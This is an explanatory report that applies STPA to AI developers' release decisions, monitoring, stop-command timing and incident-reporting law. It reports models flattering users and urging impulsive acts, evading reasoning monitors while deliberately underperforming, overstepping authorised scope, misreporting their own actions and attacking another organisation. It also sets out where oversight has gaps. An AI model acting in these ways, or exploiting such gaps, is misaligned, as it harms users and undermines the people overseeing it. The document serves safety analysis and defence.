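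InfoCom reported in December that OpenAI had also proposed common standards requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability threshold. The requirement would depend on a model's abilities instead of its planned compute. OpenAI suggests basing the threshold partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies would find it hard to compare their scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

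## Release decisions

At the invented developer, the release board takes over once a training run has produced a model worth using. People often speak of a release as one event, but the board has at least five control actions, and each calls for different information:

| Control action | What the board needs to know |
|---|---|
| Allow internal use | Which company systems the model can reach; whether it stays within the tasks that staff give it |
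| Release to some users | What the model can do with the tools they will have; how well the safeguards hold |
| Widen access | What happened among the first users |
| Restrict | Which uses cause harm, and whether a limit can separate them from the rest |
| Withdraw | Evidence of harm; every product that uses the model; whether an earlier version can replace it |

A company may also need to withdraw a model that no customer has used. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated the unnamed research model that played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face.

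### A safety framework as a decision rule

A published safety framework fixes in advance how certain findings should change the board's decision. Without one, the board would decide every case from scratch, under strong pressure to approve whatever was ready. In STPA's terms, the framework is the board's decision rule, and the board's process model is what it believes about the AI model and its safeguards. Test results are technically feedback, but they make up most of the process model for board members who have not studied the AI model themselves, because those members have little else to go on.

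OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them;
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

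A model at this level needs stronger safeguards during development and before release. The board therefore needs correct beliefs about what the model can do and whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

Like a safety case, a framework covers only the hazards its writers have thought of. Mylius found that the companies' frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to identify hazards, but no systematic method.

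### Unsafe approvals and withdrawals

Four hazards matter for release:

- **U-1:** People can use a model for serious attacks that its safeguards do not block.
- **U-2:** A model in use encourages people to harm themselves or others.
- **U-3:** A model in use acts beyond what its users have authorised.
- **U-4:** People cannot use a model they need, for no safety reason.

The release board is the controller in every row of the next table. The last column lists what the board needs in order to tell whether the UCA applies to the decision it is making.

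| UCA | Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve-1 | Not provided | Does not approve a safe model that customers need to find flaws in their own software | U-4 | Test results; customers' needs |
| Approve-2 | Provided | Approves general release of a model that can carry out attacks its safeguards do not block | U-1 | Tests of the model and its safeguards |
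| Approve-3 | Provided | Approves an update when no test covers a harmful behaviour that the company's own rules discourage | U-2, U-3 | The rules and the list of tests |
| Approve-4 | Too early | Approves internal use before anyone has tested whether the model stays within its authorised tasks | U-3 | The test records |
| Approve-5 | Lasts too long | Keeps a trial open after the company has removed a safeguard that the trial relied on | U-1 | A list of the safeguards in force |
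| Withdraw-1 | Not provided | Does not withdraw a model that is encouraging users to harm themselves | U-2 | Evidence from use |
| Withdraw-2 | Provided | Withdraws a harmless model that customers depend on, with nothing to replace it | U-4 | Evidence from use; a list of earlier versions |
| Withdraw-3 | Too late | Withdraws a model after criminals have used it to break into a hospital's computers | U-1 | Reports of misuse |
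| Withdraw-4 | Stops too soon | Withdraws a model from the chat application but not from other products that use it | U-2 | A list of those products |

An analyst could write every row before the model exists. On the day of the decision, company records are enough to check Approve-3, Approve-4 and Approve-5, but checking Approve-2 requires knowing what this particular model can do.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

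In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company considered this a safety concern because people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

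Before the launch, the update's results generally looked good on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. Those with the new version seemed to like it. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users seeking help to cause direct harm. OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to block launches.

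None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company explicitly discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to spend time talking to each new model. Some of these expert testers reported that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good test results. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

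The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives, to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the update was gone about five days after the first users received it.

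This fairly quick withdrawal was possible because OpenAI still had the old version and ran the model on machines it controlled. A developer that lets people download a model cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded, just as LAION could not withdraw copies of its dataset.

The unsafe control action (UCA) is *OpenAI approves the update for all ChatGPT users when the update encourages their anger and impulsive decisions.* A full analysis would name the person or committee that approved it, but OpenAI's account refers to the decision-makers only as "we".

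The flaw in their process model was the belief that a version users liked also behaved well. The way OpenAI had trained the update made this belief especially unreliable. One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which reinforced answers that users approved of. The A/B test then judged the result using measures that included such ratings. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test of approval even if it has other faults. OpenAI acknowledges that its A/B tests lacked the right signals, but it does not make this connection, which is an inference from its description of the training and testing.

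The decision rule was also at fault. The decision-makers had received useful feedback from the expert testers, but nothing required them to investigate it before launching.

### Finding the flaw without predicting sycophancy

Before the launch, an analyst could have asked, for each behaviour the Model Spec discouraged, which test would reveal it and whether a bad result could block a release. The analyst would have found no test for sycophancy, which is an instance of Approve-3. Finding this gap did not require predicting that the update would be sycophantic, because the Model Spec had already named sycophancy as a behaviour to avoid.

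The analyst could also have compared the reward signals with the launch tests. If both depend on the same kind of user rating, the tests are a poor check on the training. This finding would hold even if nobody at the company had thought about sycophancy.

Both findings look more decisive in hindsight than they would have at the time. A comparison with the Model Spec might have produced a long list of behaviours without tests, and STPA would not have put sycophancy at the top. A simpler constraint might have worked better: *If expert testers report a problem that the existing tests cannot confirm or rule out, the release must wait until somebody has investigated it.* This would delay some harmless updates, so a company would have to decide how much delay to accept.

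OpenAI later adopted a similar rule, promising to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality flaws, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned optional early trials for some updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to explain the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones in future. The blocking rule is the most important of these changes because it also covers problems that sycophancy tests would miss.

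OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better signal, but users can stay satisfied with bad advice for a long time.

### Releasing GPT-6 Astra and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

By 2026, OpenAI had to make release decisions about models with much more dangerous abilities. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. OpenAI acted before it had a firm answer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and would slow Astra's development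 until the right safeguards were in place.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. In expert-led assessments, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. OpenAI also concluded that Astra's safeguards were now strong enough for release.

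Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had "ever broadly deployed". But only a small group of testers could initially use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with access for more defenders to follow.

That restriction works only as well as the safeguards that enforce it. When OpenAI tested Astra with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, the model refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as programs that detect misuse, must catch the rest. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI accepted more of hazard U-4 to reduce U-1.

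The evidence on whether Astra would exceed its authority was mixed. OpenAI set up bait targets in a simulation based on the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the test that had led to the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But in other simulations, the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised *supply-chain attacks*, which tamper with software that other people install, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A board that saw only one of these results would have a misleading picture of how the two models compare.

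OpenAI had planned to release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but news that it had shelved the model came on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. The model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations that the original report did not name.

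Jain said the new model was less likely to give up when a task became difficult, but that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A board that looked only at how many tasks the model completed could have mistaken part of the problem for an improvement.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its dangerous abilities because it judged the safeguards adequate, but it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. In April 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress, whereas in September 2026 a model's inaccurate reports of its own actions helped stop a launch. This change is consistent with the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update, although that summer's incidents had given it other reasons to be careful.

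Jain also said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. This does not establish what bar applies to internal use, where an agent that exceeds its authority may have access to the company's own code. OpenAI did introduce an alignment test that can block internal use of Astra and similar models, which addresses Approve-4.

### Turning the board's uncertainty into tests

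To avoid Approve-2, the board has to find out whether this particular model can carry out attacks that its safeguards do not block. STPA helps by asking why the board might wrongly conclude that it cannot. Each loss scenario then leads to a requirement for the tests:

| Why the board might be wrong | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The model saw the test problems during training | Use some problems published after the training data were collected |
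| Training rewarded the same signal that the test measures | Include a measure that played no part in training |
| Several changes looked good separately but interact badly | Test the exact version that users will receive |
| The safeguards hid what the model can do | Test with the safeguards off as well as on |
| The model deliberately did badly | Look for hidden abilities without relying on the model's written reasoning |
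| The board saw a bad result and approved the model anyway | Decide beforehand which results block a release and who can overrule them |

Some of these requirements match what OpenAI did or learned. Astra scored 100% on a public test of attack skills, but OpenAI worried that the model might already have seen the problems. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws while taking it. The GPT-4o update illustrates the risk from interactions, since OpenAI thinks its sycophancy may have come from combining changes that had each looked beneficial. OpenAI did evaluate the combined version, but it did not have the right test for sycophancy.

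The hardest case is a model that deliberately underperforms. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this in evaluations, the model could do so without being caught by the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI has largely seen such evasion only when it pushed the model to evade monitoring, but it concluded that developers need other ways to check a model's alignment. Until developers have other ways, the feedback the board receives depends partly on the cooperation of the model it is judging.

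Experts have to judge what test result is good enough for release, because STPA does not set a threshold. Whether refusing 91.5% of the attempts is enough depends on how many of the remaining attempts the other safeguards catch and how much harm a single success could do. Sometimes the experts' tests will not provide enough evidence to decide.

### Anthropic's new rule on pausing

Anthropic gave this kind of uncertainty as one reason for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework of its type. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment.

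*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, compares the two rules. Under the old rule, Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach the next capability level and the required safeguards were not ready, though a footnote allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same level without equivalent ones. Under the new rule, Anthropic starts from a lower standard and adopts stronger measures if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

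Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy keeps the existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons, but turns many stronger ones into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall risk and explains why the company is continuing. It must also publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. If Anthropic justifies proceeding partly by arguing that it adds little to existing risk, its directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

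Anthropic (2026) explained that its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It also argued that less careful developers could take the lead if it paused while others continued, and it cited "heightened competition" in a statement quoted by Firstpost.

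It also argues that if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold leads to an expensive pause, a company has a reason not to declare it. In STPA terms, the decision rule can then distort the process model, because staff may interpret an ambiguous test in the way that lets work continue. Version 3.0 reduces this pressure, but only by removing the pause that was supposed to protect the public.

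The change angered many people who had believed the old commitment was firm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A LessWrong commenter on Karnofsky's post claimed that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

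Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own commitments. They point out that Anthropic largely assesses itself, since its Risk Reports require outside review only in narrow circumstances. Still, they became more positive about the change after studying it closely, especially because they think the roadmap and the Risk Reports add transparency that helps compensate for what was dropped. They also preferred an honest policy to one that Anthropic would not follow.

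Their argument is reasonable, but it leaves a gap in the control structure. A Risk Report can better inform the directors and the public, yet Anthropic could publish one that describes an unacceptable risk and still release the model. Under the old commitment, that release would at least have been a visible breach.

Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. Both keep the industry recommendations, the roadmap and the Risk Reports. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) that the company announced plans in October for a further policy on the pace of development, because rules about releasing dangerous models might not be enough.

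Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in an essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models while its safety and security measures caught up. Scripps News covered the announcement in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei still rejects a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and he describes Anthropic's actions as voluntary. A company can pause without a rule that requires it, but outsiders then have no rule for judging when it should pause or resume.

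Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models. The wait addresses Approve-4 only if someone tests the model during those two weeks and has the authority to extend the wait.

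## Feedback channels and the power to intervene

Anthropic's 14-day wait gives its staff time to notice a problem before a new model starts work on future models. Once a model is in use, a company may have only minutes to respond. Its response depends on what its controllers find out and what they have the authority to do. At the invented developer, the monitoring team learns only about sessions that a monitoring program flags, and can only suspend a user's access. If an employee sees an agent behaving strangely inside the company, the team will not hear about it unless the program also flags the session.

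### Where the information comes from

A developer can learn what its models are doing from at least six sources:

| Source | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring program | Suspicious activity in almost any session | Flags far more sessions than people can read |
| Human audit | Whether a flagged session is really dangerous | Covers only a few sessions |
| Staff | Problems that no program looks for, including bad decisions by managers | Staff may fear the consequences of reporting |
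| Users | Harm in everyday use | Reports come after the harm, and users may like a harmful answer |
| Outside testers | Weaknesses that the company has overlooked | The company decides what they can examine |
| Regulators and other companies | Effects outside the company; problems that other developers have had | Usually slow |

Public documents describe monitoring and human audit in the most detail. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a generic developer in which automated systems filter and summarise alerts, and an audit team reviews a few dozen cases a week. The underlying figures come from different companies. OpenAI reported that it monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and escalated about 1,000 moderately serious cases in five months, or roughly seven a day. Anthropic reported that its staff reviewed about thirty summaries a week.

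A small audit team can work carefully and still fall behind. If the team receives 40 cases a week and can read 30, its backlog grows by 10 cases a week. After six weeks, a new case waits two weeks, unless the team takes urgent cases first.

Filtering alerts before they reach the audit team also creates hazard H-3 on Carlucci and colleagues' list, in which only automated components have filtered critical information before a person sees it. Their constraint is that people must have access to the unfiltered data. Nobody can read all of it, but the audit team could read a random sample of the alerts that the filter discarded. Mylius's control structure also includes a "periodic evaluator" that tests the monitors and the human auditor with simulated attacks. Without such tests, the team could not tell whether a week without alerts meant that nothing had happened or that the monitoring had stopped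 working.

Someone also has to receive the information. The generic company has a second monitor that searches old sessions, but the documents do not name anyone who receives its results. Employees can report worrying behaviour in an internal chat channel or anonymously, but Carlucci and colleagues found no channel for telling employees what happened next, so someone who reports a problem may not know whether anyone has dealt with it. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not evaluate how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models.

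Developers can also warn one another. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum to share information about exploitable flaws, capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and threats to their models. The forum is an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. How members use the agreement in practice is unclear.

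### The timing condition

Good information is of little use if it arrives too late. For a Stop command to prevent a harm, the following must be true:

*detection time + decision time + execution time < time to harm*

Both sides start from the action that triggers the harm. Detection ends when the information reaches someone who can act, decision ends when that person gives the command, and execution ends when the process has stopped.

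Carlucci and colleagues express a similar idea in hazard H-6, in which an agent works faster than its overseers can detect and intervene. Their constraint requires the delay to be shorter than the agent's "operational velocity", but an engineer could not test this as written because it compares a time with a speed. Comparing the delay with the time to harm fixes this, though the company then needs to estimate that time for each kind of harm.

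The public documents provide one of the necessary figures, a review delay of about 30 minutes, which Carlucci and colleagues attribute to OpenAI. The other figures in this example are assumptions, chosen only for illustration. Suppose a coding agent takes ten actions a minute, the reviewer needs 10 minutes to decide, and the Stop command needs 5 minutes to take effect. The whole response takes 45 minutes, during which the agent takes another 450 actions. Whether this is fast enough depends on the harm:

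| Harm | Assumed time to harm | Does a 45-minute response prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends a private file to an outside server | 1 minute | No |
| An automated pipeline puts the agent's faulty code into a live service | 30 minutes | No |
| Faulty code enters the shared codebase after a human review | 1 day | Yes |

Cutting the review delay to 5 minutes would reduce the response time to 20 minutes, which is short enough to keep the faulty code out of the live service but far too long to protect the private file. For harms this fast, the company needs a control that acts beforehand, such as a blocked connection or a rule that a person must approve the transfer.

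The company could also give itself more time by slowing the agent down or holding back its outputs until the overseers catch up, as Carlucci and colleagues suggest. If it held every outgoing file for an hour, a 45-minute response would be fast enough. But OpenAI's newer rule for its most serious alerts allows up to 30 minutes for the decision, so the response could take 65 minutes and the file would already have left. A longer hold would be safer but would delay legitimate work.

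The 45-minute figure is probably optimistic for two reasons. First, the 30 minutes start when an interaction ends, and some agents work for hours or days at a time. If an agent takes a harmful action ten minutes into a two-hour task, the review delay starts 110 minutes after the action, and the response comes 155 minutes after it. Second, Carlucci and colleagues describe the 30 minutes in one place as a monitoring delay and in another as the delay before human review. If the figure covers only the automated monitor, a person will see the case even later.

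Real decisions can also take much longer than 10 minutes. In July 2026, OpenAI began stopping its evaluations about five and a half hours after an alert. To let outsiders check the timing, Carlucci and colleagues propose that developers give an auditor confidential data on the time between alert and intervention, and publish only aggregate figures.

### Three controllers and 22 unsafe control actions

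The late Stop command is one result of Carlucci and colleagues' STPA of a company's internal use of a coding agent. They reduced the company to three controllers: the software engineer who gives the agent its tasks, a safety and security oversight function, and the agent itself, which changes the company's codebase. The engineer and the agent are also controlled processes.

They identified eight hazards. Besides H-3, H-4 (safeguards too weak for the model) and H-6, these are:

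- **H-1:** The agent has more permissions than its task requires.
- **H-2:** Its work enters the company's systems without effective independent checks.
- **H-5:** Its task goes beyond what the company has validated it to do.
- **H-7:** It has influenced the tests, monitoring tools or training data that the company uses to evaluate it.
- **H-8:** Other systems depend on it in ways that prevent a safe shutdown.

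The three controllers have seven control actions between them, for which Carlucci and colleagues list 22 unsafe control actions (UCAs):

| Controller | Control action | UCAs | Example of a UCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | Kill the agent's current instance | 4 | Does not do so when the agent has stopped responding |
| Software engineer | Give instructions by chat | 4 | Corrects the agent after it has finished the task badly |
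| Software engineer | Change permissions | 3 | Leaves the agent with more access than it needs |
| Safety and security oversight | Kill the agent's current instance | 3 | Does so after the agent has produced harmful output |
| Safety and security oversight | Replace the agent's output with a trusted model's | 2 | Replaces normal output |
| AI agent | Write code | 4 | Starts before it has the full specification |
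| AI agent | Run commands | 2 | Runs commands that go beyond its task |

None of the 22 concerns an action that stops too soon or lasts too long. This makes sense for killing an instance, which happens at once, but not for replacing the agent's output, which may need to continue for some time. An analyst could add that *the oversight function stops replacing the agent's output before anybody has found the cause of the problem.*

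The simple structure also treats oversight as a single box that covers the monitors, the audit team and the incident responders. The analysis can therefore establish that oversight acted too late, but not which of these groups caused the delay. Carlucci and colleagues chose this level of detail to keep an exploratory analysis manageable, but a company would need to model each group separately.

For the final step, Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, which they verified. These were too detailed to be useful for such a simple control structure, so a separate instance of the model grouped them into general types. The paper's text gives the number of types as about 30, but its table lists 35. Nineteen concern the controller's own reasoning or the feedback it receives, and the other 16 concern commands that do not arrive or do not work as intended.

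### When the Stop command comes too late

In UCA-4.3a, the oversight function kills an instance of the agent after it has already produced dangerous or harmful output. Carlucci and colleagues trace this to four types of loss scenario, including procedural delay and delayed feedback.

With *procedural delay*, the controller recognises the danger but the company's rules hold up the response. Suppose the invented developer's duty officer receives an alert at 14:00 that an agent is deleting customer records. The officer understands the alert at once, but the procedure requires a manager's approval, and the manager is in a meeting until 15:00. Everyone follows the rules, and the agent continues deleting records for an hour. A better monitor would make no difference. The company needs a rule such as *the duty officer may stop any agent without prior approval and must inform the manager afterwards.*

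*Delayed feedback* affects an earlier stage. In another version of the same case, the duty officer has full authority to stop the agent, but the alert waits in a queue from 14:00 until 15:00. The customer loses the same records, yet changing the approval rule would achieve nothing. The requirement this time is that *an alert about the deletion of data must reach the duty officer within a set number of minutes, and the system must alert somebody else if the officer does not acknowledge it.*

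The other two types are a high volume of routine data that hides the warning, and automated systems that take in the harmful output before the command arrives. In the second case, the agent may stop immediately while its faulty code keeps spreading. The duty officer would then also need authority to halt the pipeline that distributes the code.

Carlucci and colleagues' full table links UCA-4.3a to hazards H-1, H-2 and H-4, but not to H-6, which concerns timing. Only two UCAs are linked to H-6, and both are actions by the agent. An engineer who started from H-6 and followed the links would therefore miss the late Stop command. The omission is easy to correct, but it suggests that a team should check the links in both directions.

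Giving staff the power to stop an agent quickly also has risks. If an operation deletes old data before writing the new version, a sudden stop can leave the database with neither. Unnecessary stops can also erode trust and make colleagues less willing to cooperate with the next one. Staff who know that a stop could break something will hesitate. This is another reason for a company to prevent H-8, since a safe way to shut an agent down reduces the time staff take to decide as well as the damage.

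### When security staff lack authority

Mylius examined a delay that has more to do with power than procedure. He based his analysis of the research agent on a safety case sketch published by Korbak and colleagues. The system is the whole AI company, with the internet outside its boundary. Mylius identified 18 hazards and focused on the first, a leak of sensitive data, and the resulting loss of intellectual property. He then selected four UCAs to illustrate different kinds of cause, without claiming they were the most important.

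One of them, UCA7.3, is the safeguards team's delay in shutting the agent down. In the loss scenario, the team detects an attempt to send data out, but the company is under commercial pressure to finish an important research project. Mylius lists four causes:

- The goal of rapid research conflicts with the security rules.
- The team wrongly believes that it can let the agent finish the task safely if it increases the monitoring.
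- Security staff do not have the authority to enforce a shutdown when research managers resist.
- The people who decide underestimate the damage from a leak compared with the cost of a delay.

The agent keeps working under closer observation and eventually manages to send the data out. Research managers also learn that they can override a shutdown rule when a deadline is near.

Detection works in this scenario, so the company could spend heavily on faster alerts and still lose the data. It needs to settle the question of authority before an incident, when no particular project is at stake. One possible constraint is that *the safeguards team can shut the agent down on its own authority, and research managers cannot restart it until somebody outside the project has reviewed the case.* Research managers could reasonably object that a false alarm might set them back by days. A time limit on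 the outside review would shorten the delay without returning the decision to the people with the deadline.

The scenario is hypothetical, so it cannot show how often commercial pressure delays a shutdown. Carlucci and colleagues list a similar cause, in which controllers know the safe action but taking it would harm them or their organisation. But they cite Mylius and thank him for comments on their work, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

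In another of Mylius's scenarios, a program issues a command to reset the agent's memory, but a bug prevents the reset from working fully and nobody checks the result. The same could happen with a Stop command, so a duty officer needs confirmation both that the command was sent and that the agent has stopped.

Mylius also suggests extending the analysis to senior managers, regulators, computing providers and network operators, since they may be able to limit the harm when the company cannot. If developers shared their loss scenarios with governments, officials could use them to rehearse a response.

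### What California requires developers to report

Most of these analyses place regulators outside the developer's control structure, but regulators also need feedback. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) creates several reporting duties, and most of the reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page links to a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents.

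| Report | Who must make it | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | Developers of the most compute-intensive models | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same developers | 24 hours after discovering the risk | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Those developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services |

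The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers:

- theft of, unauthorised access to or tampering with a model's weights (its internal numbers) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
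- a model's deception of its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, if it reveals a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

Only the last of these can apply before anybody has suffered harm. It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would qualify, because it does not appear to have injured anyone and lawyers could disagree about whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the sense the law requires. If it did qualify, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, more than three weeks after the attack began. The deadline runs from discovery, and OpenAI discovered its agents' involvement on 20 July. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore report very late and still comply.

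According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants SB 53 broadened to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would address the detection delay, which a reporting deadline cannot do.

The office also has little power to intervene. It must review developers' incident reports and may review those from the public, but SB 53 does not authorise it to pause a training run or withdraw a model. The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to report, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is a weak control action against a company with billions in revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature.

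These reports are too slow to stop an incident in progress, but they could help prevent the next one. Some of Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations dated back to April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If Anthropic had discovered the problem promptly and a regulator had warned other developers, OpenAI might have checked its own evaluations more carefully. SB 53 does not set up such a warning system. It lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention other developers. From 2027, the office must also produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information on incidents, which may leave out the details another company would need.

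New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on advanced AI that cover incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its own law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

### Protection for staff who report

Staff reports are especially valuable when the problem is a manager's decision, because a program that monitors the model will not detect it. In Mylius's scenario, someone on the safeguards team might be the only person willing to tell the directors that the agent is still running.

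Under SB 53, developers may not stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers or punish them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules for developers. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, managers with authority over the employee, and colleagues in risk roles who have the authority to investigate. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

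Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. They must show the reports and responses to directors and officers at least once a quarter, except to those whom a report accuses. These duties partly fill the gap that Carlucci and colleagues found, because they require feedback to the person who made the report. But the law covers only serious cases, and an employee who mentions a strange session in the internal chat may still hear nothing.

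The larger limitation is that the law protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Lawmakers removed contractors from the protections, according to the legislative analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards that critics had wanted. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees, but it concerns violations of the law, and a dangerous decision may be legal.

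At the hypothetical developer, a platform engineer might discover that a test machine has an indirect route to the internet, and a contract data labeler might notice signs of planted documents. SB 53's protections don't cover the contractor, and they may not cover the engineer, depending on how a court reads the engineer's job description. Without waiting for the law to change, the company can open its anonymous channel to everyone who works on the pipeline, send each report to someone with the authority to act on it, and tell the person who made the report what happened as a result.

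## How well the method performs and what it costs

An experienced engineer could find some of the gaps described so far, such as an output filter whose threshold nobody sets, without any formal method. STPA is worth the expense to an AI developer only if it reveals important hazards that informal discussion or an older method would miss. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of STPA with these alternatives at an AI company, so the evidence comes from aircraft, cars, ships and a chemical plant.

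### A fire that the HAZOP team did not foresee

Chemical engineers often use a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a design and asks what could make the plant deviate from the designers' intentions, for example by stopping the flow through a pipe. Leveson considers Jamal and colleagues' 2022 study of a fertiliser plant the most scientific comparison of HAZOP with STPA. Thomas, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, appears to be an author of the study too.

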